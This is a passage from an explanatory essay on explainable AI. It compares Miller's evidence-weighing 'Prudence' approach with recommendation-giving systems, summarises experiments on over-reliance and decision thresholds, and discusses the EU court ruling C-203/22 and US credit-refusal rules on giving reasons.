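A second position is that explanations should above all be faithful, and that people should learn to read them. Hewitt and colleagues propose an ambitious version, in which people learn new words for a machine's concepts. Learning to read such explanations could be hard. The AI students in the robot study had studied the kind of program that chose the moves, yet only a few guessed what the numbers meant, and many trusted them anyway. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists who used tools for inspecting a model tended to make quick, superficial judgements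 about whether it was sound. Training in AI evidently does not by itself prepare people to read a particular explanation. They would probably also need practice with feedback, which is realistic for a radiologist who uses one system every day but not for someone who applies for one loan.

Miller has moved to a third position. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends who give advice. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against that idea and any alternatives you suggest. Most AI systems that explain their recommendations, including those that give contrasts, are like Bluster because they present only the evidence that supports them. Miller proposes systems like Prudence, which would present evidence for and against each option and need not recommend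 any. They are meant for decisions that are important and infrequent enough for people to take their time.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It calculates how strongly each feature supports each price:

weight of evidence = log[P(feature given this price) ÷ P(feature given another price)]

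If 60% of expensive houses and 20% of other houses are very well built, good construction has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A negative weight would count against a high price. In the experiment, 302 people judged 12 houses, and the program was wrong about six of the houses.

| What people saw | Agreed when the program was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
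| Its answer and the evidence on that answer | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices, no answer | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on all three prices also gave the best probability estimates, and took no longer than the others. But they still followed the evidence when it was misleading. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed to a medium price, and everyone in this group who explained their answers had chosen medium.

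These results favour Miller's proposal partly because the program was wrong so often. If it had been right about 90% of houses and people had behaved the same way, those who saw its answer would have been right up to 77% of the time, and those who saw evidence on every price up to 73%. These are upper limits, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. Withholding the recommendation makes people less accurate when the system is good, and the loss grows as the system improves.

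A later experiment found a subtler difference. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. What differed was how much evidence people wanted before they accepted a theme:

threshold = −0.5 × [z(share of real themes accepted) + z(share of false themes accepted)]

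Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people with no AI. Recommendations lowered the threshold, and recommendations with explanations lowered it most, by 0.34.

Benk and Miller treat this as a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on how serious it is to accept a false theme compared with missing a real one. The starting threshold was about 1.16, which would fit someone who accepts half of the real themes and 1% of the false ones. If that person's threshold fell by 0.34 and their ability to tell real themes from false ones stayed the same, they would accept about 63% of the real themes and 2.4% of the false ones. That seems worthwhile in a word puzzle, but for a forensic analyst deciding whom to accuse, the same change would more than double the number of innocent people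 accused.

People who worked without a recommendation also took much longer here, 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9 for those who got only a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) raises the related objection that weighing evidence is hard work and people may prefer a simple recommendation. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which of the two friends they preferred, all but three chose Prudence. But in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, and people liked those designs least. People may want a prudent adviser in principle but a quick answer at work, which is another reason to doubt the premise that their preferences are stable.

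### Where the law requires reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires some organisations to give people meaningful information, on request, about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

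The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't follow it. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

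The ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible, so a company can't offer a pleasant story that doesn't describe what it did, or simply hand over the raw formula. Customers don't have to find the explanation satisfying. Under a related right in the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

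In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, at least on request. Under the rules, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If a bank told Maria only that she was "high-risk", that may not be enough either, even if it sounds reasonable.
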